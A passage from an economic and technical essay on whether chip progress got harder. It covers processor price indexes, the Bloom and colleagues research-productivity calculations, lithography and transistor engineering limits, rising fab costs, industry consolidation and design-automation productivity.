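Byrne and colleagues reply that an index based on features misses improvements, since performance kept rising after clock rates stopped rising. In their data, the average list price of newly introduced processors fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, while performance on the SPEC test that makes most use of multiple cores rose by 29 percent a year after 2004. By this simpler calculation, the price per unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year. The hedonic estimate of the decline is higher because buyers paid a large premium for the fastest chips. In most years after 2006, a processor that was 10 percent faster cost almost 30 percent more.

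31 percent seems a better guide to technical progress than either 42 or 3.5. The same calculation gives about 37 percent for 2000–2004, when performance rose 41 percent a year, so the slowdown was modest and much smaller than in the official index. Flamm's slower price declines may also partly reflect Intel's effort to raise its margins after 2010, when AMD was a weak competitor.

Memory prices don't depend on Intel's price lists, and the rate at which they fell also varied. The price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by about 45 percent a year in the late 1970s, 17 percent in the early 1990s and 46 percent in the late 1990s. Korean price indexes for DRAM were almost flat between 2011 and 2016. Trade disputes and the small number of remaining producers explain some of this variation, so not all of it reflects technology.

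### Was there a single exponential?

The same product can improve at different rates on different measures. According to Intel's 2015 figures, the area per transistor fell about 23-fold between 2002 and 2014, but the cost per transistor fell only 9-fold because processing became more expensive. Clock rates barely rose after 2004. Performance improved at a different rate, which depended on the program.

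In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued more generally that people had stretched Moore's claim to cover processor performance and the economics of computing, and that the common versions of the law did not fit the data. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in 2003 that growth was still exponential, even if the doubling time varied.

Kurzweil's answer is good enough for claims about the long run, since improvements of several hundred thousand-fold are hard to describe in any other way. It is less helpful for measuring research productivity, because a 50 percent change in the growth rate changes measured productivity by 50 percent too. A constant 35 percent is a fair average for transistor counts, but density improved faster for a period starting in the mid-1990s, and speed improved much more slowly after 2004.

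### The slowdown after 2014

Intel's two-year cycle ended with its 14-nanometre node in 2014. In 2015 Intel expected the 10-nanometre node to follow about three years later, with a 41 percent lower cost per transistor, but the first products did not arrive in volume until late 2019. Flamm calculates that, even if Intel achieved the full reduction, the delay slowed the decline in cost per transistor from 21 percent a year to just under 10 percent.

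Other manufacturers kept introducing new nodes, but the names exaggerate the progress. TSMC was making "10-nanometre" chips by early 2017, using a process that industry observers considered only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre process. Some parts of a chip almost stopped shrinking. The standard cell for on-chip memory takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which entered production in 2020, and the second version of its 3-nanometre process, from 2023. Processors that devote much of their area to memory therefore gain less from a new node than the increase in logic density suggests.

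Manufacturers also found ways to add transistors without making them smaller. The memory maker Micron stopped shrinking its flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) at 16 nanometres and began stacking the memory cells in layers. It could do this with existing manufacturing processes, which was cheaper than shrinking the cells again.

Processor makers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece. Its successor, the B200 of 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces of 104 billion each. The number of transistors per package therefore rose 2.6-fold in two years, faster than Moore's law, but the number per piece of silicon rose only 1.3-fold.

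## How far would chips have got on the research effort of 1971?

If chip firms had kept research effort at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, according to estimates by Bloom and colleagues. Counts actually grew 35 percent a year, which amounts to about a 3.4 million-fold rise. Constant effort could therefore have produced about ten of the nearly 22 doublings, and the rest depended on increasing that effort.

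This result is calculated from their figures, but they do not report it. It assumes that the research equation would still have held if the industry had done far less research.

### Holding effort constant

Take λ = 1 and β = 0.2, set the 1971 transistor count to 1, and keep S fixed. Growth then starts at 35 percent a year and slows as A rises:

growth rate of A = 0.35 × A^(−0.2)

A^0.2 grows at a fifth of this rate. Multiplying that by A^0.2 itself gives the amount it gains each year, which is always 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07. After t years A^0.2 is therefore 1 + 0.07t, and

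A = (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)^5

After 43 years the bracket is 4.01, and its fifth power is 1,037.

| Year | Doublings since 1971, effort growing | Doublings since 1971, effort constant | Yearly growth, effort constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 21% |
| 1991 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 15% |
| 2001 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 11% |
| 2014 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 9% |

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, processors in 2014 would have had about as many transistors as processors actually had in 1991, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years.

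When λ is 1, the transistor count depends only on the total research firms have done so far, not on when they did it. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry did as much research as it would have done in about 275 years at the 1971 rate. At that rate, it would therefore have reached the transistor counts of 2014 in the 2240s.

The returns to research effort, r, are about 5 whatever the value of λ, but λ does affect what happens when effort stops growing. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, the extra ones contributed less, and the industry would have lost less by not hiring them. With λ = 3/4, β is 0.15 and the formula becomes

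A = (1 + 0.15 × 0.35 × t)^(1/0.15)

This gives a rise of about 2,600-fold, or 11.4 doublings, with growth still at 11 percent a year in 2014. A λ of 1/2 gives about 13 doublings. Some economists have suggested that λ could be above 1, because researchers benefit from each other's presence. A λ of 1.25 gives 9 doublings. Bloom and colleagues write that there is no consensus on the right value, so the answer is roughly 9 to 13 doublings.

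There are two other reasons to treat the thousandfold figure as rough. First, in the equation, research productivity falls only because the technology advances. Bloom and colleagues mention other possible causes in the wider economy, such as established firms doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, or governments spending relatively less on basic research. If these explain part of the fall in chip research productivity, the true β is lower and constant effort would have achieved more. Second, the equation implies that a small staff can make any advance given enough time. If some steps needed a large sum at once, an industry of 1971's size might never have reached its tenth doubling.

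### Other measures of effort and progress

The next table repeats the calculation with λ = 1 for several of the effort series and density. Byrne and colleagues estimate that density rose about 29 percent a year.

| Output and effort series | r | Doublings, effort growing | Doublings, effort constant | Share achieved with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count, narrow effort | 7.3 | 22 | 12 | 54% |
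| Transistor count, baseline effort | 5.1 | 22 | 10 | 47% |
| Transistor count, broad effort with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 4.6 | 22 | 10 | 44% |
| Transistor count, Intel's effort only | 2.6 | 22 | 7 | 33% |
| Density, baseline effort | 4.3 | 18 | 8 | 47% |

Leaving aside Intel, which started from a very small base, constant effort gives roughly half of the doublings.

The share is the same for density as for the transistor count, although r is different. This isn't a coincidence. If growth was steady and λ is 1, the share is

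ln(1 + x) ÷ x

where x is the natural logarithm of the total rise in effort. For an 18-fold rise, x is 2.89 and the share is 47 percent. The growth rate of the technology doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether A is the number of transistors, their density or their width. That makes the share a more reliable result than r, which changes with the unit.

### Chips compared with corn and the whole economy

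Of the series in which research productivity fell, chips had the lowest β by a wide margin. They can look like a bad case of diminishing returns because their research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, compared with 5.3 percent in the US economy as a whole.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Rise in effort needed per doubling, at steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15-fold |
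| Sales of listed US firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 6.1% | 6.8 | 111-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research | 9.9% | 7.2 | 147-fold |

The last column is 2 to the power β. One crop series did even better than chips. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly when Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection.

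The yearly fall in research productivity is β multiplied by the growth rate of the technology. That is about 7 percent for chips (0.2 × 35) and about 5 percent for the US economy (3.4 × 1.5). Each doubling of the transistor count reduced chip research productivity by only 13 percent, but there were almost 22 doublings in 43 years. US productivity, growing at 1.5 percent a year, takes about 46 years to double, and that one doubling reduces research productivity by more than 90 percent.

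Bloom and colleagues therefore conclude that chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry expanded it so quickly. That follows from the equation, since the faster effort grows, the sooner the technology reaches the point where further progress is harder. They also write that research grew faster in semiconductors than in any other part of the economy, but in their own tables effort on corn and soybean seeds grew faster, by almost 8 percent a year.

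Chip research grew faster than US research overall, which rose 4.3 percent a year. If chip research had grown at only that rate, r implies that growth in transistor counts would eventually have settled at about 22 percent a year, or a doubling every three years. Doubling every two years therefore depended on both weak diminishing returns and unusually fast growth in research effort.

Comparing β across fields has the same problem with units as comparing r. A doubling of transistors is not worth the same as a doubling of a country's productivity, and chips have a low β partly because transistor counts grow so fast. Using transistor width instead would double β to 0.4, still far below the figure for the economy. To get a β of 3.4 for chips, A would have to measure something that improved by only 2 percent a year.

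The share of progress that constant research effort would have produced doesn't depend on units, and it is similar for chips and the US economy. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If we treat productivity growth as steady over that time, constant effort would have produced about 45 percent of it, measured in doublings, compared with 47 percent for chips. Chips improved far more for each doubling of effort, but their progress depended on growing effort about as much as the economy's did.

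### Why expect constant growth at all?

DeLong, who was not surprised by the growing number of researchers, also objected to using exponential growth as the baseline. He argued that economists shouldn't always assume it just because exponential models are easy to write down.

His numbers are broadly consistent with the later ones. He counted 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s, and the 25-fold rise in research effort in the draft he read equals 4.6 doublings. Dividing the density doublings by the effort doublings gives an r of 5.4, close to the final estimate.

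The same dispute comes up over crops. An essay in an OECD book gives an example in which constant research effort keeps adding the same absolute amount to yields, while their yearly growth rate falls from 1.5 to 1.0 percent.

Bloom and colleagues use exponential growth mainly because they are testing a hypothesis, found in many economic models, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate. They reject this hypothesis, which implies that a permanent subsidy for research would raise the growth rate permanently. In these models a new idea typically raises incomes by a percentage rather than a dollar amount, and Bloom and colleagues say that patent statistics for most of the 20th century are consistent with this.

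DeLong's objection is therefore stronger against those models, and against the word "harder", than against the estimate. Guzey and colleagues doubt that anyone still believed the hypothesis. They quote a 2018 interview in which Paul Romer, who proposed the best-known of these models in 1990, agreed that some kind of diminishing returns was needed to fit the long-run data.

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistors per chip would have risen an estimated thousandfold by 2014. The rise would have been 16-fold if each researcher had added a fixed number of transistors per chip each year (β = 1), and 3.4 million-fold if each had added a fixed percentage (β = 0). Under the thousandfold estimate, the researchers of 2014 would have added about 260 times as many transistors per chip each year as the same number of researchers did in 1971, but the growth rate would have fallen by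 three-quarters. We could therefore describe research productivity as rising or falling, depending on the baseline, but the estimate for constant effort would be the same.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

The blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues are optimistic in one respect, since they accept that progress is continuing as usual and ask only how much research it takes. For chips, the extra research was small compared with the gain. Over the whole period, the industry did about six times as much research as it would have at the 1971 level, and its chips ended up with about 3,300 times as many transistors as they would otherwise have had.

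On the pessimistic reading, these gains in the growth rate don't last unless effort keeps growing. If the industry had doubled its effort in 1971 and then kept it constant, with λ = 1, growth would have jumped to 70 percent a year. By 2014 it would have fallen to 10 percent, compared with 9 percent without the increase. Transistor counts would have doubled 14 times by then instead of ten. In the very long run, the advantage would approach a limit of five doublings, which is r.

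*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short essay on the Progress Forum, combines the two readings. It argues that ideas get harder to find but that people also get better at finding them, by becoming more efficient and putting in more resources, and that growth depends on the balance between these two effects. Since growth has sped up over the long run, the essay concludes that the second effect has generally been stronger. In chips, the two effects roughly cancelled out between 1971 and 2014.

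Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The technology would slow if research merely grew more slowly, even if it never shrank. With an r of about 5, halving the growth of research effort to 3.4 percent a year would eventually have lengthened the doubling time from two years to four.

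## Why did each generation need more research and capital?

Research became less productive largely because chipmakers used up the easier ways of shrinking transistors. For decades, making a new generation mostly meant printing the same kind of transistor at a smaller size. In the 2000s, the next patterns became too fine for the light used to print them, and smaller transistors began to overheat. The solutions took years of research and made manufacturing slower and more expensive.

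### Printing finer lines

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print depends on three quantities:

feature size = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

Feature size here means half the distance between neighbouring lines in a dense pattern. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the light-sensitive film and computer corrections to the mask. According to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, k1 has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

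Manufacturers moved from light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres to 365, then 248, then 193. Next they increased the aperture. imec's *High-NA EUVL*, from the Belgian research institute, describes how putting water instead of air between the lens and the wafer raised NA by 45 percent. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives the resulting NA as 1.35. With k1 at its limit, the smallest feature is then

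0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

The same calculation for four kinds of machine gives:

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, dry | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| 193 nm, immersion in water | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

An immersion machine therefore can't print lines less than about 71 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, in one exposure. At the 7-nanometre node, the tightest metal lines were 36 to 40 nanometres apart.

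Chipmakers got round the limit with multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they print and etch every other line, coat the wafer again, and print the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask. Two passes can halve the spacing to 36 nanometres, but only if k1 is at its physical limit, so the finest layers could need three or four passes. Each pass adds coating, exposure and etching, and another chance of misaligning the patterns. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next for EUV* reports that this method extended 193-nanometre light to the 10- and 7-nanometre nodes but reached its limit at 5 nanometres. Nodes from 40 nanometres down already depended on immersion, according to the OECD, so the industry went through several generations without a shorter wavelength or larger aperture.

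EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the light used before it. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The largest mirrors in ASML's newest machines are a metre across and smooth to within hundredths of a nanometre. Chipmakers first used EUV to mass-produce logic chips in 2019 (De Simone, Lorusso and colleagues, *High NA EUVL*, 2022). An EUV machine can print lines 36 to 40 nanometres apart in a single exposure, because that spacing requires a k1 of 0.44 to 0.49.

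Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* lists a research machine from 2001 that could print features of about 34 nanometres, slightly finer than the limit for immersion lithography. Turning EUV into a production tool took another 18 years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research over five years, partly for EUV, and also bought shares in the company.

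An EUV machine now starts at about $220 million, and a High-NA machine costs about $380 million, according to the consultancy Simon-Kucher. The newer machine costs 1.7 times as much and can print features 1.7 times smaller. The reason for buying it is similar to the reason for adopting EUV. *Turning another EUVL resolution knob* (Hogan, 2025) quotes Intel's lead technologist for the machine as saying that it "avoids excessive multipatterning".

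Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues report in *The High NA EUV exposure tool* that resolution improved about a hundredfold over 35 years. Shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of 32, and the move to EUV alone accounted for three-quarters of that on a logarithmic scale. A larger aperture and a lower k1 contributed much less, and k1 can't go much lower.

### Why shrinking stopped being enough

Transistors ran into trouble at about the same time. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

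capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), times the voltage squared, times the frequency. Under Dennard scaling, engineers reduced each dimension and the voltage by 30 percent. Capacitance fell to 0.7 of its old value and voltage squared to 0.49, while frequency rose to 1.43, so power per transistor fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half. Twice as many transistors then fitted on the same area without producing more heat.

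Around 2005, engineers could no longer reduce the voltage at this rate. If the voltage stays the same, the product is 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles at every node.

A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. To run well on a lower supply voltage, it also has to switch on at a lower voltage, and reducing that threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. The insulating layer under the gate also leaked, because by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick and electrons could tunnel through it.

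Engineers responded by changing the materials and shape of the transistor:

| Change | Early commercial use | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Intel, 90 nm, 2003 | Stretching or squeezing the crystal lets current flow more easily |
| New gate materials | Intel, 45 nm, 2007 | A hafnium-based insulator can be thicker, and leak less, without weakening the gate's control |
| FinFET | Intel, 22 nm, 2011 | The channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate on three sides, which reduces leakage |
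| Gate-all-around | Samsung, 3 nm, 2022; TSMC, 2 nm, 2025 | The gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side |

These changes accumulated because each new design kept most of the earlier improvements. To make a gate-all-around transistor, for example, a manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into strips, etches away the silicon-germanium, and coats every side of the remaining sheets with insulator and metal. The old flat transistor needed none of these steps. Manufacturers have also begun to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) discusses this change alongside the move from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors.

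The effect is visible in the cost of processing wafers. In the Intel figures that Flamm reproduces, the cost per square millimetre rose by 9 percent from the 130- to the 90-nanometre node, by 14 to 18 percent at each of the next four nodes, and by 29 percent from 22 to 14 nanometres. Intel may have smoothed these numbers, but they are consistent with the engineering history.

### What a leading fab costs

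Rock's law is the observation that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years, or rises about 19 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) traces it to Gordon Moore, who credited Arthur Rock, an Intel board member.

The measured increase was slower. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that the cost of a leading-edge fab rose 11 percent a year over 25 years, doubling about every six and a half years, and reached roughly $7 billion in 2017. Lithography accounted for most of the increase. With the cost of developing the manufacturing process included, the rise was 13 percent a year between 2001 and 2014.

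If a fab cost $7 billion in 2017, growth of 11 percent a year would bring the cost to about $16 billion in 2025, while Rock's law would bring it to $28 billion. Recent estimates span this range. Simon-Kucher puts the cost of an advanced fab at $15 billion to $20 billion, more than twice that of a 14-nanometre fab in the 2010s. The analyst firm International Business Strategies puts a 2-nanometre fab at $28 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*.

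A fab can cost more because it is bigger, so this rise is not by itself proof that chips became harder to make. In 2010 Toshiba was planning an $8.5 billion fab for flash memory. Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, points out that it would process 240,000 wafers a month. That works out at $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers a month, which memory makers had already been paying for ten years. He also reports that depreciation per wafer, the share of the plant's cost charged to each wafer, had been flat for 20 years. Because wafers had got larger, depreciation per unit of area had fallen.

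Companies had good reason to build larger plants. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the minimum cost-effective size for a DRAM fab at 100,000 wafers a month. Like the cost of a plant, the cost of a wafer can mislead when sizes change. EEJournal's *Costs for Sub-20nm Wafers put Another Nail in Moore's Law's Coffin* (2018) reports that the cost per wafer more than doubled between the 130- and 90-nanometre nodes, but the newer wafers had more than twice the area, so the cost per unit of area hardly changed.

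A plant's cost also depends on its location. Construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, although the equipment costs about the same, according to Semiconductor Digest. The building accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's cost, according to Quartz (2026), so doubling construction costs would add 20 to 30 percent to the total with no change in technology.

Even for the earlier period, Hutcheson's figures are incomplete, because depreciation leaves out labour, materials and maintenance. Flamm cites an estimate that the total cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, more than doubling over the period. But yields also rose, so the cost per square centimetre of working chips grew more slowly. A large part of the rise in fab prices in the decades before 2010 therefore seems to have paid for more output.

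That is no longer true at the leading edge. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates capital costs for a fixed capacity, and the figures from International Business Strategies allow the same comparison:

| Process | Capital for 50,000 wafers a month | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory, 2010 | $1.8 billion | Calculated from Hutcheson's figures for Toshiba |
| 5 nm logic | $16 billion | Creative Strategies |
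| 3 nm logic | $20 billion | International Business Strategies |
| 2 nm logic | $28–30 billion | Both firms |

The jump from the first row to the second is partly because a processor needs many more layers of wiring than flash memory. The price increase from 5 to 2 nanometres is more informative, at 75 to 88 percent in about five years, or 12 to 13 percent a year, for the same number of wafers. Fab prices rose about as fast in the earlier decades, but the fabs were also getting larger then.

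Each generation needed more capital partly because manufacturers could reuse less of their old equipment. Creative Strategies estimates that they reused 60 to 70 percent of it at the last major transition, and that the share is falling sharply as they adopt gate-all-around transistors and move power wiring to the back of the chip. Market power may be another cause. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so their price may reflect a lack of competition as well as the difficulty of making them.

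These are analysts' estimates, and some earlier ones exaggerated the trend. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) compared CSET's estimates with his own firm's model, which he says closely matches TSMC's reported spending. CSET's capital cost per wafer was similar to his at 90 nanometres but diverged steadily at smaller nodes. Its wafer prices were too low at 90 nanometres and too high at 5. Jones sells a rival model, but he identifies a clear mistake. CSET assumed that equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value each year, whereas TSMC writes its equipment off completely over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half.

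The capital cost per transistor still falls between the 5- and 2-nanometre nodes if density rises by more than 75 to 88 percent. Logic circuits may gain that much density, but on-chip memory barely shrank over much of that range, so its capital cost per transistor almost certainly rose.

### How many firms could keep up

Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. GlobalFoundries then withdrew, leaving Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

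Intel was less far behind TSMC and Samsung than its node names suggest, because its 10-nanometre process was roughly equivalent to their 7-nanometre processes, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin* reports that TSMC and Samsung were the only foundries, or companies that make chips for others, offering 7- and 5-nanometre processes, down from about six foundries at the leading edge a decade earlier.

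Production became even more concentrated than the number of firms implies. Patel and Koch wrote that by October 2024 TSMC was making all the notable leading-edge logic designs, including Intel's. They discuss four companies at 2 nanometres because Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, is trying to join the other three.

Thompson and Spanuth think it very plausible that rising fixed costs drove firms out. The cost of a fab and its process rose 13 percent a year, but the chip market grew only 5 percent a year between 1996 and 2016. If the leading firms had split the market evenly, the fall from 25 firms to four would have raised each survivor's share by about 14 percent a year. Together with market growth, that would have covered the rising costs. Intel already had a dominant share, so it had less to gain when other firms left. Its fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to more than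 100 percent over a decade.

They projected that if the trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this to show that the trends could not continue, and the market did grow faster. TSMC alone expected revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The whole industry averaged about $86 billion a quarter in 2016.

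At 13 percent a year, the cost of one fab and its process grows about fivefold in 13 years, but over roughly the same period the number of leading firms fell by a factor of six. If each firm had developed one process and built one fab per generation, the industry's total cost would have fallen slightly. In practice, the remaining firms built several fabs each, but they didn't have to develop the process again for each one.

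Research spending stopped growing for much of the 2000s while new nodes kept arriving. This may be partly because fewer firms were solving the same problems separately, so the industry duplicated less research in developing each generation. If so, the technical work got harder faster than the measured fall in research productivity suggests.

### Research spending and capital spending

Research effort in the research equation includes the work of developing a new process, but not the cost of building factories to use it. A company that builds a second copy of a working factory can sell more chips, but it has not made transistors any smaller. Supporting the "bought" account therefore requires evidence that research spending rose, and the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues estimate is for research alone. Figures that combine research with factory construction, such as the $183 billion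 that Thompson and Spanuth say Intel spent on both over a decade, can't be used to work out how much research each doubling took.

Research and capital spending partly overlap. Engineers can't develop a process without running test wafers through expensive machines, and they continue to solve problems after a fab opens. Chipmakers also pay for other companies' research when they buy equipment. ASML, for example, recovers its development costs through the price of its machines. Bloom and colleagues already include equipment makers' research in their total, so adding the full cost of fabs would count some of it twice.

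Capital spending also rises and falls with demand, as TSMC's recent budgets show. The company typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on capital, according to Conversable Economist. For 2025 it planned to spend $40 billion to $42 billion, about a quarter of the $160 billion projected for the whole industry, according to Simon-Kucher. Its budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, of which it had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to UDN's *台積資本支出站上千億美元…還要再等等*. It spent about $101 billion in the previous three years combined.

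TSMC's 2026 budget is about 50 percent larger than its plan for 2025, but the company also expects its sales to grow by 44 percent in dollars and says the spending reflects strong demand, including for AI. Other manufacturers are expanding too. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* projected a second consecutive year of double-digit growth in world capacity for the largest wafers. If the cost of a given capacity is rising by 12 to 13 percent a year, that would explain less than a third of the increase in TSMC's budget, even if all the money went to its most advanced processes.

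## Did better computers speed up chip design?

Better computers made chip designers much more productive. By the industry's estimate, an engineer could design about 300 times as many logic gates in a year in 2011 as in 1990. More than half of that gain, measured in doublings, came from copying existing designs. Design software mostly helped engineers use the transistors that factories supplied, and it didn't make those transistors smaller.

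A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes a simple function, such as whether two inputs are both on. Designing a chip means deciding which gates it needs, how to connect them and where to put them, and then producing the pattern for each mask. Engineers once drew these patterns by hand and cut them out of a red film called Rubylith. Electronic design automation (EDA) software now does most of this work.

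### From hand drawing to software

In the early 1960s, engineers predicted a circuit's behaviour with whatever equations suited the case, according to *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000). Franklin Branin of IBM then showed how to describe a circuit as a network, producing a matrix of equations that a computer can solve. SPICE, the best-known circuit simulator, solves such equations in many small time steps. It let engineers test a circuit without building it, but it is too slow for a whole processor. At National Semiconductor, James Solomon wrote simplified models that ran up to 100 times faster, according to EEJournal.

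Layout soon outgrew pencil and paper too, and companies such as Calma and Applicon sold computer systems for drawing the shapes. People still had to look for wires that were too close together or wrongly connected. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz calculated that a leading chip would fill 6,400 pages at the scale of one close-up plot. Layout-checking programs find such errors by comparing each shape with its neighbours, so the computing they need grows with the number of shapes.

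Logic synthesis automated choosing and connecting gates. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language, and software turns the description into gates. With earlier methods, computing time grew exponentially with the size of the circuit. IBM's system, first used in production in 1982, made many small local improvements instead of searching for the best circuit. Its developers reasoned that hand-designed logic wasn't optimal either.

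Placement and routing programs determine where each gate goes and how the wires run between them, and the resulting layout must let signals arrive on time. IBM's timing program from the 1970s worked through the gates in order and calculated the latest arrival time at each, instead of tracing every path through the chip. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of gates, so faster computers alone would not have been enough to trace them all.

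Verification, or checking that a design does what it should, needs a huge amount of computing. Engineers used to find many logic errors only after they had built the machine. The 3081 mainframe was the first IBM product to rely on simulation to find them earlier, and simulation caught 84 percent of the errors before the hardware existed. By 2000 the standard was above 96 percent.

On an IBM workstation of the late 1990s, a simulated PowerPC 601 processor ran at 350 clock cycles a second, and a simulated system of eight newer Power3 processors ran at only 10. IBM therefore spread the work over hundreds or thousands of workstations. Together they could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend, as many as a one-gigahertz chip runs in a second.

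This is a direct case of tool feedback, because the workstations ran on IBM's own processors and helped check their successors. But larger chips offset much of the benefit. Simulating one cycle of a chip with twice as many gates takes roughly twice as much work, so a computer twice as fast only keeps the simulation from slowing down. Some of the largest improvements came from better methods and special hardware. IBM made simulation 10 to 100 times faster by calculating the chip's state only at the end of each clock cycle. Its purpose-built simulation machine ran a multiprocessor model at 250 to 1,000 cycles a second, compared with half a cycle a second on a mainframe.

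### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s many people in the industry expected design to fall behind manufacturing. William Spencer, who led the American research consortium SEMATECH, showed a chart in which chip complexity grew by about 60 percent a year and design productivity by only 20 percent. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) gives SEMATECH's 1997 figures as 40 and 20 percent.

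After ten years, a chip that used all the available transistors would need 18 times as many engineer-years at the first pair of rates, but just under five times as many at the second. The second pair is closer to Moore's law, under which transistor counts rise 41 percent a year. The 20 percent figure was also uncertain, because the industry was only beginning to learn how to measure design productivity, as Richard Howard of Lucent Technologies wrote in *Design and test* (1998).

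The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was an industry plan for the technology that future chips would need. Its *Design* (2001) called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress. Yet Foster reports that the industry never felt the effects of the gap.

One reason is that productivity grew faster than 20 percent a year. Using figures from the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest, ITRS's *Design* (2011) estimates that an engineer designed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, a rise of 31 percent a year. Multiplying the individual gains in its list gives this breakdown:

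| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Factor | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing blocks from earlier designs | 18 | 4.2 |
| Putting many identical processor cores on a chip | 2 | 1.0 |
| Better software for layout, verification and high-level design | 5 | 2.3 |
| Engineers who take a block through every stage | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 300 | 8.2 |

Reuse and repetition supplied 5.2 of the 8.2 doublings in productivity, so the 300-fold gain is not evidence of a 300-fold gain from computers. But this split understates the role of software. The 1990 starting point already includes hardware description languages and earlier tools, and reuse also depends on software, since engineers need tools to adapt an old block to a new process and check that it works with the blocks around it.

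Reusing ready-made blocks became normal over this period. Gartner data in *Looking into the crystal ball* (Sangiovanni Vincentelli and Sciuto) show that the average design contained about 10 of them at the 250-nanometre node and 97 at the 32/28-nanometre node. Designers could also fill space with memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times.

The gap didn't close completely. At 41 percent a year, transistor counts would have risen about 1,450-fold between 1990 and 2011, nearly five times as much as productivity. Designing a full-sized chip with no more repetition than Gartner assumed would therefore have taken about five times as many engineer-years in 2011 as in 1990.

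### Design costs with and without new tools

ITRS also estimated what chips would have cost to design if productivity had stayed at its 1990 level:

| Example chip | Logic gates | Estimated hardware design cost | Cost at 1990 productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld organiser, 2001 | 3 million | $15 million | $342 million |
| Portable consumer device, 2011 | 48.9 million | $25.7 million | $7.7 billion |

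The model divides the number of gates by the number an engineer can design in a year, then multiplies by the yearly cost of an engineer and their software. The 2011 chip needed about 41 engineer-years, compared with about 12,000 at the old rate. The 300-fold difference between the two costs is just the productivity gain in another form, so it isn't independent evidence. Companies also wouldn't have paid $7.7 billion to design such a chip. They would have made simpler ones, as ITRS acknowledges.

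The productivity figures are uncertain. A Japanese roadmap group put productivity in 1999 at 6 to 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's estimate, depending on whether it counted new or reused logic. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints that the well-known ITRS cost chart was based on one company's inputs and a single design.

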